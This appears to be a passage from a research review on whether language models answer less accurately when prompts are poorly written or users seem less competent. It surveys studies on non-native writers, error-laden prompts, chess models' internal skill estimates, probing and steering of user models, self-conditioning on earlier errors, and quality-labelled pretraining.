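Experimenters can keep a question's wording the same and change only what they tell the model about its writer. Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024) did this in *Native Design Bias* with 12,519 texts by 124 people, most of them non-native speakers of English. Each person filled in the missing part of an exercise so that a given answer would be correct. For example, a contributor would see a tweet and the answer "people were not okay", and write a question to match.

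When the models had no information about the writers, the writers' backgrounds made little difference to accuracy on tasks with an objectively correct answer. GPT-4o was right about 94% of the time for native speakers and 93% for non-native speakers, and no other model had a gap of more than about a point. Most of the writers had advanced English, so the gap might be larger for people who struggle with the language.

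Information loss could easily explain a gap of this size. The contributors wrote part of each question, and one unanswerable question in a hundred would be enough to lower a score from 94% to 93%.

On one task, GPT-4o even did better with less fluent writing. Contributors wrote short food reviews to match a rating from 1 to 5, and the model had to infer the rating. It was right for 84% of the non-native speakers' reviews but only 77% of the native speakers', which it often read as more positive than the writer intended. Quality matching doesn't explain this result. A likelier reason is that fluent writers express their opinions less literally, which would make their ratings harder to infer.

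Reusens and colleagues then told the models to respond as if they were interacting with a native or a non-native speaker, and sometimes deliberately gave the wrong label. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the objective tasks.

| Model | Native writer, labelled native | Native writer, labelled non-native | Non-native writer, labelled native | Non-native writer, labelled non-native |
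|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 84 | 83 | 83 | 81 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 94 | 93 | 93 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87 | 85 | 86 | 84 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 88 | 63 | 87 | 63 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 83 | 83 | 83 | 82 |

Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy depended almost entirely on the label. This is weaker evidence than it seems that an estimate of the user matters more than the writing, because much of the drop in accuracy came from the model answering in a language other than English. It gave 668 replies in Spanish and 25 in French, regardless of the writer's native language. Reusens and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it followed the instructions or their software could recognise the right choice, so a correct answer in Spanish might well have been marked wrong.

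Claude 3 Haiku also lost points for its format, because it explained the options when it should have given only its choice. An assistant might reasonably add an explanation for someone who is still learning the language. The labels therefore show that a model's beliefs about the user can change how it replies, but are weak evidence that those beliefs make its knowledge less available.

A model also has to recognise that a writer is non-native before it can treat them differently. When Reusens and colleagues asked models to guess, GPT-4o correctly identified only 436 of the 8,255 non-native prompts and GPT-3.5 identified 3,080, partly because models often gave no definite answer. These writers were proficient, so their prompts may contain too few signs of non-native writing for either explanation to matter much.

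### Mistakes in an instruction

In a translation task, researchers can add mistakes to the instruction without changing the text to be translated. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025) added errors to four translation prompts. Some versions contained misspellings, such as "Tranzlate dhiss", and others contained a learner's simple or awkward phrasing, such as "You translate this text to". The researchers left the language names and the passage unchanged. Six models then translated 500 passages for each of three language pairs.

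Misspellings did more harm than awkward phrasing. Across the models and prompts, the correlation between a prompt's similarity to the original and the translation's score was 0.49 for ordinary spelling errors, 0.75 for phonetic spellings and 0.18 for awkward phrasing. With one of the four prompts, translations tended to be better when the phrasing was more awkward. The choice among the four original prompts affected the scores more than the great majority of realistic errors did.

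Schmidtová and colleagues read samples of the output to find out what had gone wrong. The translations themselves stayed much the same, but the models added unwanted text, such as "here is your translation" or a copy of the original sentence. They also translated into the wrong language more often when the prompt contained many errors. GPT-4o mini was an exception, because its lower scores usually meant worse translations, at least until the prompt became unreadable.

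If the models were matching the quality of the prompt, the translations themselves should have been worse, because someone who can't spell "translate" is unlikely to be a good translator. For most of the models, information loss explains the results better. The passage and the language names made the main task clear, but errors could obscure the instruction to give only the translation. Imitation is a more plausible explanation for GPT-4o mini's results than for the other models'.

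The models often produced a valid translation even when Schmidtová and colleagues replaced so many letters at random that the prompt began "Reaajaky fgo trormm". Sometimes the model first tried to correct the prompt or decode it as a cipher. Random errors affected translation quality more consistently than natural ones, with a correlation of 0.77. People rarely make such errors, which are weak evidence of a writer's education, so this result suggests a robustness failure. But the random errors also reached much higher levels than the natural ones, which makes the two hard to compare.

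Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash explained its choice of words more often as the number of errors in the prompt increased. It may have been adapting to a user who seemed to need help with languages. If so, inferring this about the user made its answers longer but no less correct.

### Weaker prompts for writing tasks

A request for a story or an email often exists only in the user's own words, so poor writing can damage the request itself. Zhou and colleagues studied such requests with FABLE, a dataset of 190,911 English versions of prompts that real users had written in Chinese. They had a language model translate each prompt at set skill levels, from 1 to 4, for content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling, punctuation and similar details). One prompt translated at the lowest level begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate".

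The 34 models that answered the same 5,000 prompts did not copy misspellings or grammar errors from them. The evidence that models mirror higher-level qualities of a prompt comes from only three other models, Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. When a prompt had weaker content, organisation or vocabulary, their responses were weaker in the same respects. But prompts with better grammar and mechanics tended to get responses with lower writing scores.

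A chatbot that matched the quality of its prompts would produce this mirroring, but some of it has a simpler cause. The tasks included editing and translating text from the prompt, and an edited essay keeps ideas and vocabulary from the original however skilled the editor is. When the user asks for an email or a story, a vague request gives the model less to work with, so a thin response could be due to missing information.

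Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, rated the overall quality of the 34 models' responses from 1 to 5. Each extra point for the prompt's content, vocabulary, grammar or mechanics went with a response rated 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. By comparison, a model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher. If the effects add up, the response to a prompt at the top level in all four respects would be rated 0.8 to 1.4 points higher than the response to a prompt at the bottom level.

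Content and mechanics had larger effects than vocabulary and grammar. The models gave worse responses to prompts with more misspellings but did not misspell more words themselves, which is hard to explain by imitation. Zhou and colleagues suggest that content and mechanics affect how clearly a prompt communicates the request, which is an explanation based on information loss. Imitation also doesn't easily explain why fiction prompts with a richer vocabulary received slightly worse stories.

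The ratings are too rough to show whether the weaker responses contained more false statements. On a sample of 100 responses, the judge's scores correlated at 0.55 with human raters' scores. The judge is also one of the 34 models and belongs to the same family as 11 of them. It gave accuracy a separate score, but Zhou and colleagues based their main result on the overall score, which also reflects helpfulness, creativity and detail.

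### How much meaning the prompts lost

Zhou and colleagues tried to vary the writing without changing the meaning. People rated how well 100 of the translations preserved the original request, giving an average of 4.13 out of 5. The ratings barely correlated with the skill levels the researchers had asked for, which is evidence against information loss. With only 100 translations, though, the researchers could easily have missed a correlation of 0.2.

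The way the poor prompts were made gives another reason for doubt. To reach the lowest level of content, the translating model had to make the ideas "vague, off-topic, or insufficient to evaluate". Its instructions defined the lowest level of grammar as one where communication often breaks down. Following these instructions would necessarily remove some of the meaning.

The rating method then penalised responses for any detail missing from the poor prompt. The judge compared each response with a careful translation of the original request, and did not see the poor prompt that the model had answered. Suppose a user asks for a formal letter and the poor version leaves out "formal". A friendly letter would be a reasonable reply to that prompt, but the judge would mark it down for missing a requirement the prompt didn't contain.

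As a further check, Zhou and colleagues found pairs of Chinese prompts with similar meanings and translated them at different levels of skill. Better content, vocabulary and mechanics still went with better responses from the three models they used. Organisation made almost no difference, and better grammar went with slightly worse responses. Matching the prompts makes it less likely that the weaker ones got worse responses because their tasks were harder. It doesn't rule out information loss, because the matching was done on the Chinese originals, and a poor translation could still omit details.

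A better check would be to give each poor prompt to someone who had not seen the original and have them rewrite it in good English, using only the information it contained. If the model responded to the rewritten prompt as well as to the careful translation, the poor prompt had kept everything important, and its effect must have come from the writing. If the model did no better with the rewritten prompt than with the poor one, the likely cause would be lost information.

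That check would not separate quality matching from a low estimate of the user's competence, because the writing is also the model's main evidence about the user. Researchers could add a sentence to half of the poorly written prompts saying that the user is, for example, a professional editor typing in a hurry. If the responses improved, that would favour the user-competence account, provided that the same sentence made little difference to well-written prompts.

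## Internal estimates of skill and expertise

Changing the prompt usually gives the model new evidence about both the text and the user, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. Some researchers have therefore looked inside models for an estimate of competence. The clearest results come from chess, where players have numerical ratings and a chess program can judge every move. A chess model can also be trained only to predict people's games, so any estimate such a model forms can't come from training as an assistant.

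### Reading a player's skill from the moves

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small language models on 16 million games from the chess website Lichess. Each game was a string of characters such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the models learned only to predict the next character, without being given the rules or the players' ratings. The larger model, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, still made legal moves 99.8% of the time. Karvonen sampled 100 of its games, and all of them had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the model wasn't reciting games.

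Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a higher number means a stronger player. Karvonen first trained a linear probe to predict White's exact rating from the model's activations between turns 25 and 35. The probe was wrong by 150 points on average, compared with 215 for a probe on a network with random weights. The difference is modest because most of the players had ratings between 1550 and 1900, so a guess near the middle was usually close. Karvonen then gave the probe the clearer task of deciding whether White's rating was below 1550 or above 2050.

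On this task, the probe was right 90.5% of the time with the trained 16-layer model and 69.3% of the time with an untrained one. The probe's 69.3% with the untrained model reflects clues that a simple classifier can find in almost any processing of the moves. The other 21 points came from training the model to predict the next character, which evidently led it to estimate the players' skill, presumably because strong and weak players make different moves.

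The skill probe was most accurate at the last layer, whereas the probes for piece positions reached their best accuracy by about layer 12. Karvonen suggests that the model computes the board state and a range of possible moves while it estimates the player's skill, and that this estimate then influences which move it selects.

### Changing the model's estimate

To test whether the model uses the estimate, Karvonen changed it directly:

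1. He averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games by highly rated players, and separately over 2,000 games by low-rated ones.
2. He subtracted the low average from the high one, which gave a skill vector.
3. He added a small multiple of this vector to the activations at several layers, or subtracted it, while the model played 5,000 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at its weakest setting.

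The table shows the model's score as a percentage of the available points, with a draw worth half a win. In some games, 20 random moves came before the model's first move.

| Model and opening | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal opening | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 16 layers, random opening | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, normal opening | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
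| 8 layers, random opening | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

The falls in the last column are large but not very informative, since almost any serious interference would make a model lose, though Karvonen checked that the altered models still made legal moves more than 98% of the time. The gains are better evidence, because damaging a model rarely improves its play, but they were small after a normal opening. Karvonen's explanation is that the players in the training data had an average rating of 1690, which is above the model's own ability, so it was already playing about as well as it could.

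After a random opening, the vector multiplied the larger model's score by 2.6. This resembles the Codex experiment, but with chess instead of code. The model plays worse than it can when the context contains poor play, and it recovers part of its ability when the experimenter changes an internal variable but not the context. Karvonen's probe also classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low skill. The model seems to have treated the random moves as weak play and predicted more weak moves.

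The probe had only two answers to choose from, so it had to assign these strange games to one of them even if neither fit. Random moves also lead to unfamiliar and sometimes losing positions, which may be why the score stayed well below 69.6% even with the vector. But a lack of robustness to unfamiliar positions would not by itself explain why a vector taken from ordinary games helped so much.

It is also unclear whether the model estimated White's skill or the overall level of play in the game. The probe predicted White's rating, but opponents on chess websites usually have similar ratings. Testing the probe on games between a strong player and a weak one would show whether the model estimates each player's skill separately. A chat model similarly needs to separate the user's expertise from its own to answer a beginner as an expert would.

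Some other chess models receive the ratings as input. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, built one called Allie, which reads a token for each player's strength before the first move. For a player with rating *k*, the token is

*e*ₖ = γ*e*(weak) + (1 − γ)*e*(strong), with γ = (3000 − *k*)/2500

so a rating of 1000 gives a mixture of 80% "weak" and 20% "strong". This makes it easy for Allie to distinguish the two players, but it cannot show whether a model would estimate skill unprompted. Zhang and colleagues also mention a model that played better than the people in its training games when it ran at a low temperature. That fits the earlier calculation in which a low temperature removed most of a careless writer's bugs.

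### Weak play without lost knowledge

Maia-2, the model in *Playing Dumb*, is also given the rating, so it does not have to infer it. *Playing Dumb* is useful because it shows what a low skill setting does to a model's knowledge. Jiao and colleagues kept the board and the model's weights fixed and changed only the rating, in 11 steps from below 1100 to at least 2000. They used more than a million positions in which Maia-2 found the best move at higher settings but blundered at the lowest, reducing its chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points.

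In 93.6% of these positions, the strong move dealt with at least one of the 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a piece, that the weak move did not. Yet the standard deviation of a typical probe's accuracy across the settings was only 0.57 percentage points. Probes trained at one rating also worked at the others, so Maia-2 evidently represented a threat in much the same way whether or not its move dealt with the threat.

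Jiao and colleagues greatly improved Maia-2's moves at the lowest ratings by retraining its final layer, and two checks make it unlikely that they had simply taught the model to play better. First, when they retrained the layer using only activations from the highest rating, it still chose the best move 80.0% of the time at the lowest ratings, compared with 82.8% when they used every rating. Second, when they retrained a separate version of the layer for each concept, each version usually did worse than the original layer on positions that involved other concepts, so the retraining had not improved play in general.

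Steering had the same effect, but a weaker one. When Jiao and colleagues amplified internal features associated with the relevant concept, Maia-2 found the best move in 42.7% of positions at the lowest ratings. Amplifying random features gave 16.3%, so the gain did not come simply from disturbing the model.

These results cover only positions that Jiao and colleagues chose because Maia-2 could solve them at a higher rating setting. The concepts are limited to those a program can check on the current board, which excludes long-term plans. The rating enters Maia-2 well before its final layer, so successful retraining at that layer does not show where the original model turns a low rating into a bad move. Jiao and colleagues do not claim that language models work the same way.

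Language models can also fail to use a correct answer that their activations contain. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes two kinds of probe, one trained to identify the correct option and the other to identify the option the model would choose. Both worked, but their results diverged, so the right answer could be present in a model's activations even when the model gave a wrong one. The experiment did not vary the user, but a similar test with user biographies could show whether a model that gives a wrong answer to a user described as a beginner still has the right answer in its activations.

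### A chat model's picture of its user

A chat model has to infer its user's traits from ordinary conversation. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) looked for internal estimates of four such traits in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open-weight model: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The researchers had no suitable conversations with real people, so they used language models to generate them. The 4,500 conversations for education featured users with some schooling, a high-school education, or at least a college education.

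After the user's last message, the researchers added an unfinished sentence in which the chatbot begins to state its opinion of the user's education. They then trained probes to predict the user's education from the activations at the last token of that sentence. The probes were 96% accurate on conversations not used in training.

An invented user with little schooling may well write like a stereotype of such a person, in which case education and prose quality would vary together. GPT-4, which checked the labels for the other traits, could not determine a user's education with confidence unless the user had stated it. The probes may therefore have relied on explicit statements, subtle clues in the writing, or both. These conversations cannot show whether the probes detected an estimate of the user's competence or of how well the user writes.

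Accuracy generally rose at deeper layers, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that the probes were not just picking up the raw text. Karvonen's results weaken this argument, because his probes for skill also became more accurate at deeper layers of the untrained networks.

The probes were less accurate in tests with real people. Nineteen participants talked to the chatbot while a dashboard displayed its apparent estimates about them. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Across all turns, accuracy averaged 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. All the participants had a degree, so the study did not test whether the probes could recognise a real person with little schooling.

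Chen and colleagues also steered the model by shifting its activations at layers 20 to 29. They took the directions from a second set of probes, trained on the last token of the user's message. For each of 30 questions whose answers might depend on the user's education, they produced one answer for a college-educated user and one for a user with some schooling.

GPT-4 then correctly matched the two answers to the two users in all 30 pairs. When the directions came from the first set of probes, it matched only 87% of the pairs correctly, although those probes had been slightly better at identifying users' education.

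An answer can suit its user and still be true, so this test does not measure accuracy. Some of the examples bear more directly on accuracy. Asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights, but after its estimate of the user was pushed towards low socioeconomic status, it answered that there were no direct flights. One participant asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives and got an eight-day itinerary after changing the socioeconomic setting. These are single cases, and they concern wealth rather than knowledge. Still, the Hawaii answer shows that changing the model's estimate of the user can alter a factual claim as well as the tone.

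### Expertise and reading level

Fuentes and Mueller studied expertise more directly. Their direction *e* is the average of the activations for sentences by self-described experts minus the average for sentences by novices, and none of the sentences names a profession. To read the model's estimate from a prompt, they took the activations *h* at its last token and calculated

*E* = *h* · *e* / ‖*e*‖

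which measures how far the activations extend in the expert direction.

They tested three models, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, on 2,000 questions that people in 20 occupations might ask at work. *E* responded to reasonable evidence of expertise. In nearly every occupation, it was higher when the user claimed to work in the relevant field than when the user claimed an unrelated job. It was also higher for adults than for children and, in two of the three models, higher for college graduates than for people who had never attended college.

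Steering raised and lowered the answers' reading level, which is the average of the Flesch–Kincaid grade and a score based on the share of words a typical ten-year-old would not know. Neither score measures whether an answer is true. In one example, a developer asks what to include in a first pull request, which is a proposal to change a shared program. When steered towards "novice", Llama-3-8B began by explaining what a pull request is. That is simpler than the advice it gave without steering, but it is correct and might be just what a beginner needs.

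Differences in *E* also did not always lead to differences in the answers. Changing the user's stated race or gender altered *E* in some models but had little effect on reading level. Income did affect reading level, with richer users generally getting more complex answers. But Gemma-2-9B had high values of *E* for low-income users, so something other than this direction must have contributed to the simpler answers they received.

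### Expertise in a hiring decision

Fuentes and Mueller then gave the models 111 résumés for a job in information technology and asked whether to hire each candidate. The table shows the percentage of "yes" answers when they steered with the same direction *e*.

| Model | Towards expert | No steering | Towards novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 74.6 | 49.6 | 24.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78.4 | 78.4 | 52.7 |
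| Llama-3-8B | 98.9 | 95.3 | 41.2 |

The direction affects more than vocabulary, but it does not represent the user alone. It was built from first-person statements, yet it changed the model's judgement of a job candidate when the user was the person asking for hiring advice. It might represent competence in general, or it might partly represent a favourable attitude that makes "yes" more likely.

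Llama-3-8B shows that steering can change a decision without revealing how the model normally makes it. Steering it towards "novice" more than halved its hiring rate, but when it was not steered, the candidates it rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted. Fuentes and Mueller suggest that the model relied more on traits such as adaptability and teamwork. Directions for most of these work-related traits were similar to *e*, although, oddly, the direction for experience was among the least similar. A push along one of the similar directions would also move the activations along the others.

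### Where such an estimate could come from

Finding that a chatbot estimates the user's competence would not refute the imitation explanation. Karvonen's models were trained only to predict the next character, yet they estimated players' skill and used the estimate to choose moves. A chatbot could likewise have learned to estimate competence in pre-training and kept doing so afterwards.

Fuentes and Mueller provide some evidence that this happened in their models. They compared the base models with the versions trained to follow instructions and found that this training generally raised *E* but mostly left the groups of users in the same order. The gaps in reading level between answers to adults and children, and between answers to graduates and non-graduates, were much larger after the training. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that models learn to respond according to expertise during this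 stage. On that account, models learn to estimate expertise by predicting text, and the later training makes the estimate affect their answers more.

The chess results do not prove that every chatbot's estimate comes from pre-training, because post-training could also create one. Pre-training would be a less likely source if researchers could not find such an estimate in the base model, or if the chatbot's estimate changed in response to evidence that did not affect the base model's.

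In chess, the estimate is of the players who are about to move, so a low estimate correctly predicts bad moves. But the next speaker in a chat is the assistant, whose competence need not match the user's.

### How probes and steering can mislead

The best direction for detecting a property is often not the best one for changing it. Suppose two activations each rise by 1 on average when the user is an expert, but the second has four times the variance among users of equal expertise. If the two vary independently, the best linear probe gives the second a quarter of the weight of the first because it is noisier, whereas the difference between the average activations for experts and other users gives them equal weight.

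Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two extremes in three language models. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on neutral sentences equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, the directions that steered best were closer to the difference between the averages in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. A failure to steer with a probe's direction therefore doesn't prove that the model ignores the property. Karvonen's smaller model fits this pattern. After random openings, its score rose to 31.3% with the difference between the averages and to 24.7% with the best direction from a probe.

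Steering can also damage a model. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), Llama-8B answered 64–66% of questions correctly without steering and 46–53% with it. Llama-70B's accuracy fell from 85–87% to 73–79%. Missing answers counted as wrong, and these usually came with incoherent text. So if steering a model towards "novice" lowered its accuracy, the cause might be this damage rather than a lower estimate of the user's expertise.

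Finally, one direction can mix the user's competence with the expected quality of the next text. Someone who says "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" tells us both what they know and how they would probably continue writing. Pushing along a direction built from such sentences could therefore change both at once.

### Testing whether a low estimate makes answers wrong

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Fuentes and Mueller scored their steered answers for correctness. A suitable experiment would ask factual questions and steer the activations towards "novice" without changing the prompt. Accuracy should then fall more than it does after random steering that disturbs unrelated text equally. Steering towards "expert" should also restore accuracy lost when the prompt includes a beginner's biography. This recovery would be more convincing than the fall, for the same reason that Karvonen's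 gains are more convincing than his losses. The experimenter would need to count refusals separately from wrong answers.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could build one direction from users who claim different levels of knowledge in equally good prose, and another from good and bad prose by users who claim the same knowledge. They could then push the model's activations along the part of each direction that does not overlap with the other. If only the direction for claimed knowledge affected accuracy, that would favour the user-competence account. If the two directions were almost identical, this method could not separate the explanations.

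The closest measurement of accuracy concerns a user's history rather than their competence. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) studied models that receive information from a user's earlier conversations. The models sometimes answered a factual question correctly without this history but wrongly with it, giving an answer that agreed with what the user had said before. The history shifted the final-layer activations more for wrong answers than for right ones.

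Sun and colleagues improved factual accuracy with a probe that detects when the user's history is likely to interfere. In one version, the system then subtracts the shift in activations that the history caused. This shows that information about a user can make a model less accurate by changing its internal activations. However, subtracting the whole shift removes the effect of the entire history, so the result doesn't show which part did the harm. The model could have made many of these errors by repeating the user's earlier claims, without estimating the user's competence.

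Estimating a user's expertise need not make answers less accurate. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) describes PASSING, a system that asks users questions to find out how much they know and adapts its answers to match. It made answers 4.1% easier to understand without making them less correct. But PASSING estimates expertise openly and in order to adapt its answers, so a chatbot's hidden estimate might have other effects.

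To run the missing experiment, researchers would first need to find an open-weight model that reliably gives apparent beginners more wrong answers. With the matched biographies that Poole-Dayan and colleagues wrote, accuracy fell most clearly in Claude, whose activations outside researchers cannot examine. They could examine Llama 3, which did significantly worse on TruthfulQA for the less educated users in the main experiment. With the matched biographies, though, its accuracy did not consistently fall when the user had less schooling.

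## What later training and reasoning change

Karvonen's chess models and Codex learned only to predict text, but most people use assistants that have also been through post-training. Post-training might remove the tendency to match the prompt's quality or leave it in place. It might also create a gap in answer quality between experts and beginners that the base model didn't have.

### Models that see their own mistakes

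An assistant that has made mistakes earlier in a conversation is in much the same position as Codex given a buggy file. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied this with a very long task with easy steps. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. In one dictionary, "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" −31, so the total after both is 57. The models had to state the total without writing out any working.

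Nearly all of the seven models in the main test were almost perfect on the first turn. If a model's accuracy were the same at every turn, *p*, its chance of getting through *n* turns without a mistake would be *p*ⁿ. That chance falls to one half when

*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

which is 69 turns for an accuracy of 99%. Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven, fell below one half within 15 turns. Accuracy at individual turns dropped as the task went on.

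The drop has two possible causes. Long conversations may be harder to handle whatever they contain, or a model may make more mistakes after seeing its own, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. To separate the two, they rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model changed the previous total by the right amount, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier error didn't automatically count against later answers.

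With no errors in the history, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length does some harm. Larger models lost less accuracy as the history grew. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were close to perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. But their accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, as it did for the smaller models. Sinha and colleagues report that self-conditioning increased with size, although, as with Codex, a model that starts near 100% also has more correct answers to lose.

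They attribute the effect to training on predicting the most likely continuation, as Chen and colleagues did for Codex. They compare it to a drift towards "a personality that makes errors", which is close to the idea that the model infers a careless writer. All of these models had been trained as assistants, so post-training had evidently not removed the effect.

As with Codex, the wrong answers may instead have changed how the model interpreted the task, and the experiment doesn't distinguish this from an inference about the writer.

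Sinha and colleagues found that when Gemma3-12B could see only its most recent turns, it kept going longer the fewer it saw. Hiding old turns removes earlier mistakes, but it also shortens the context, which may explain some of the gain. They also read failed runs of AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps, on three more realistic tests, and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. That estimate is rough because it is often unclear whether a given step was wrong.

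The wrong totals were the model's own answers, whereas a beginner's mistakes come from the user, which limits what the experiment can show about beginners. Putting the same totals in the user's messages would test whether the speaker matters. If accuracy fell equally in both cases, the models would be matching the text regardless of who wrote it.

### Old errors and new ones

A model can also fail at a long task by repeating one old error indefinitely, which is different from becoming careless. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) separated several kinds of failure with a task of 400 messages, each containing a short record. For each record, the model had to write the record's number in the sequence, copy its code and add two integers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to say so instead. Serval mainly tested Qwen3-8B without reasoning and kept the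 model's own answers in the context.

The model never miscounted in 8,000 steps. Serval then edited one of its answers, around the hundredth message, to raise the count by 10. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting correctly from the wrong number, so the count was still exactly 10 too high 16 to 20 messages later. This was a failure to catch an error rather than quality matching, which would have produced new counting mistakes.

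The two results are compatible, though. One mistake after about a hundred correct answers is weak evidence of a careless writer, and adding 1 is very easy. Serval points out that keeping the running total in Sinha and colleagues' task is harder, because each turn needs a lookup and an addition.

Serval also found errors that self-conditioning can't explain. In the second half of the task, the model more often failed to recognise repeated codes or reported new ones as repeats. Even when Serval counted only steps with no earlier mistake of any kind, the error rate rose from about 0.1% to more than 1%, though this increase is based on only five late errors on each of the two computers used. Inserting irrelevant text before every message had a much larger effect and made the count go wrong in all 20 runs, although the history had contained no counting errors.

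### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning models write out their working, often at length, before they answer. When Sinha and colleagues repeated their experiment with Qwen3 models in this mode, earlier mistakes no longer made later ones more likely. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards reasoning models for reaching the right answer, which may weaken their tendency to continue in the style of the context. Alternatively, the models may approach each turn afresh because the software deletes their reasoning from earlier turns. When the researchers read the models' reasoning, they found that it didn't refer back to earlier answers.

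If reinforcement learning weakens imitation in general, reasoning models should also be less affected by a beginner's carelessly written question. But if these models just ignored their old answers, the result is weak evidence about how they handle such questions, because a model can't ignore the question it has to answer.

Sinha and colleagues told Gemma3 models without this training to think step by step, but writing out the steps did not stop them from making more mistakes after a history of wrong answers. That history also contained artificial working with errors, so these models had more mistakes to imitate than the Qwen3 models did.

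Some errors in their context still affect reasoning models. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models a problem and one or two failed solutions, and told the models to check each solution before writing their own. The researchers chose problems that good open-weight models solved only some of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 21 such problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each.

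| Model | No failed solution | One failed solution | Two failed solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4 | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 84.8 | 85.7 |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4 | 65.5 | 64.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0 | 48.5 | 49.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6 | 20.5 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7 | 36.9 | 41.4 |

The strongest models lost little or nothing, while GPT-OSS-20B lost more than half of its correct answers. Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not restore their accuracy, except on MMLU, a test that depends more on knowledge than on reasoning. When the models had correctly rejected the failed solution themselves, the Nemotron models recovered most or all of their accuracy, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse.

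The models seem to have copied the structure of the failed solution. Cheng and colleagues tested this with the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. They represented each attempt as a tree of operations and measured the difference between two attempts by counting the changes needed to turn one tree into the other. After seeing a failed attempt, the models wrote attempts that were closer to it than the ones they wrote without seeing it.

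A student who pastes in a failed attempt at a problem gives the model this kind of material. On this evidence the answer may suffer, at least with weaker models. But Cheng and colleagues did not vary who had written the attempt, so the same attempt might do equal harm if a professor pasted it in.

Reasoning can also help a model recover from its own mistakes. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that, on tasks that reward step-by-step calculation, reasoning models recovered from their errors two to three times as often as ordinary assistants. On LogiQA2, a logic test, the ordinary assistants recovered more often.

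### Labelling training text by quality

If a base model averages over good and bad writers, telling it to expect a good one should improve its output. In the earlier example, a model with no context writes bugs in 22.5% of functions. If every training document had been labeled by how careful its writer was, prompting the model with the "careful" label would lower that rate to 5%, the same as the careful writers'. With no label in the prompt, the model would still write bugs in 22.5% of functions, like a model trained without labels.

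Chen and colleagues had suggested labelling Codex's training code by quality, but the general method is older. In 2019 Keskar and colleagues trained the language model CTRL on text that began with codes for attributes such as its source, so that users could ask for a given kind of text. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, marked individual sentences or lines of code in the training data as good or bad, then prompted the model for good text. Their labels covered offensive language, personal information and the formatting of Python code, not correctness, so their work shows how to apply the method but not whether it makes answers more accurate.

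Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, came closer to such a test. They had a language model rate documents for writing style, expertise, educational value, factual accuracy and efficiency, and put one of five labels, from "low" to "high", at the start of each rated document. They trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters from scratch, labelling only the documents on mathematics and code. They compared it with a model trained on the same text without labels. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

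| Test | Ordinary training | Training with labels |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 35.8 | 50.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 32.8 | 37.7 |
| MBPP (programming) | 50.2 | 58.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 40.4 | 42.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 58.1 | 56.1 |
| Average of all eight tests | 43.1 | 48.7 |

Cui and colleagues also tried the labels on the ordinary model, so the wording of the test prompt alone does not explain the gains. They still found gains in most tests with a larger model already trained on 12 trillion tokens. Further training on code raised its HumanEval score to 55.2% without labels and 65.8% with them.

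One result from Cui and colleagues fits the theory especially well. When they left out the label at test time, the model trained with labels did about as well as the ordinary one. It had apparently learned to write better mathematics and code, but did so only when the prompt included the label. A less interesting possibility is that the model did worse without the label because such prompts were unfamiliar to it. Korbak and colleagues suspected a similar effect in their own models.

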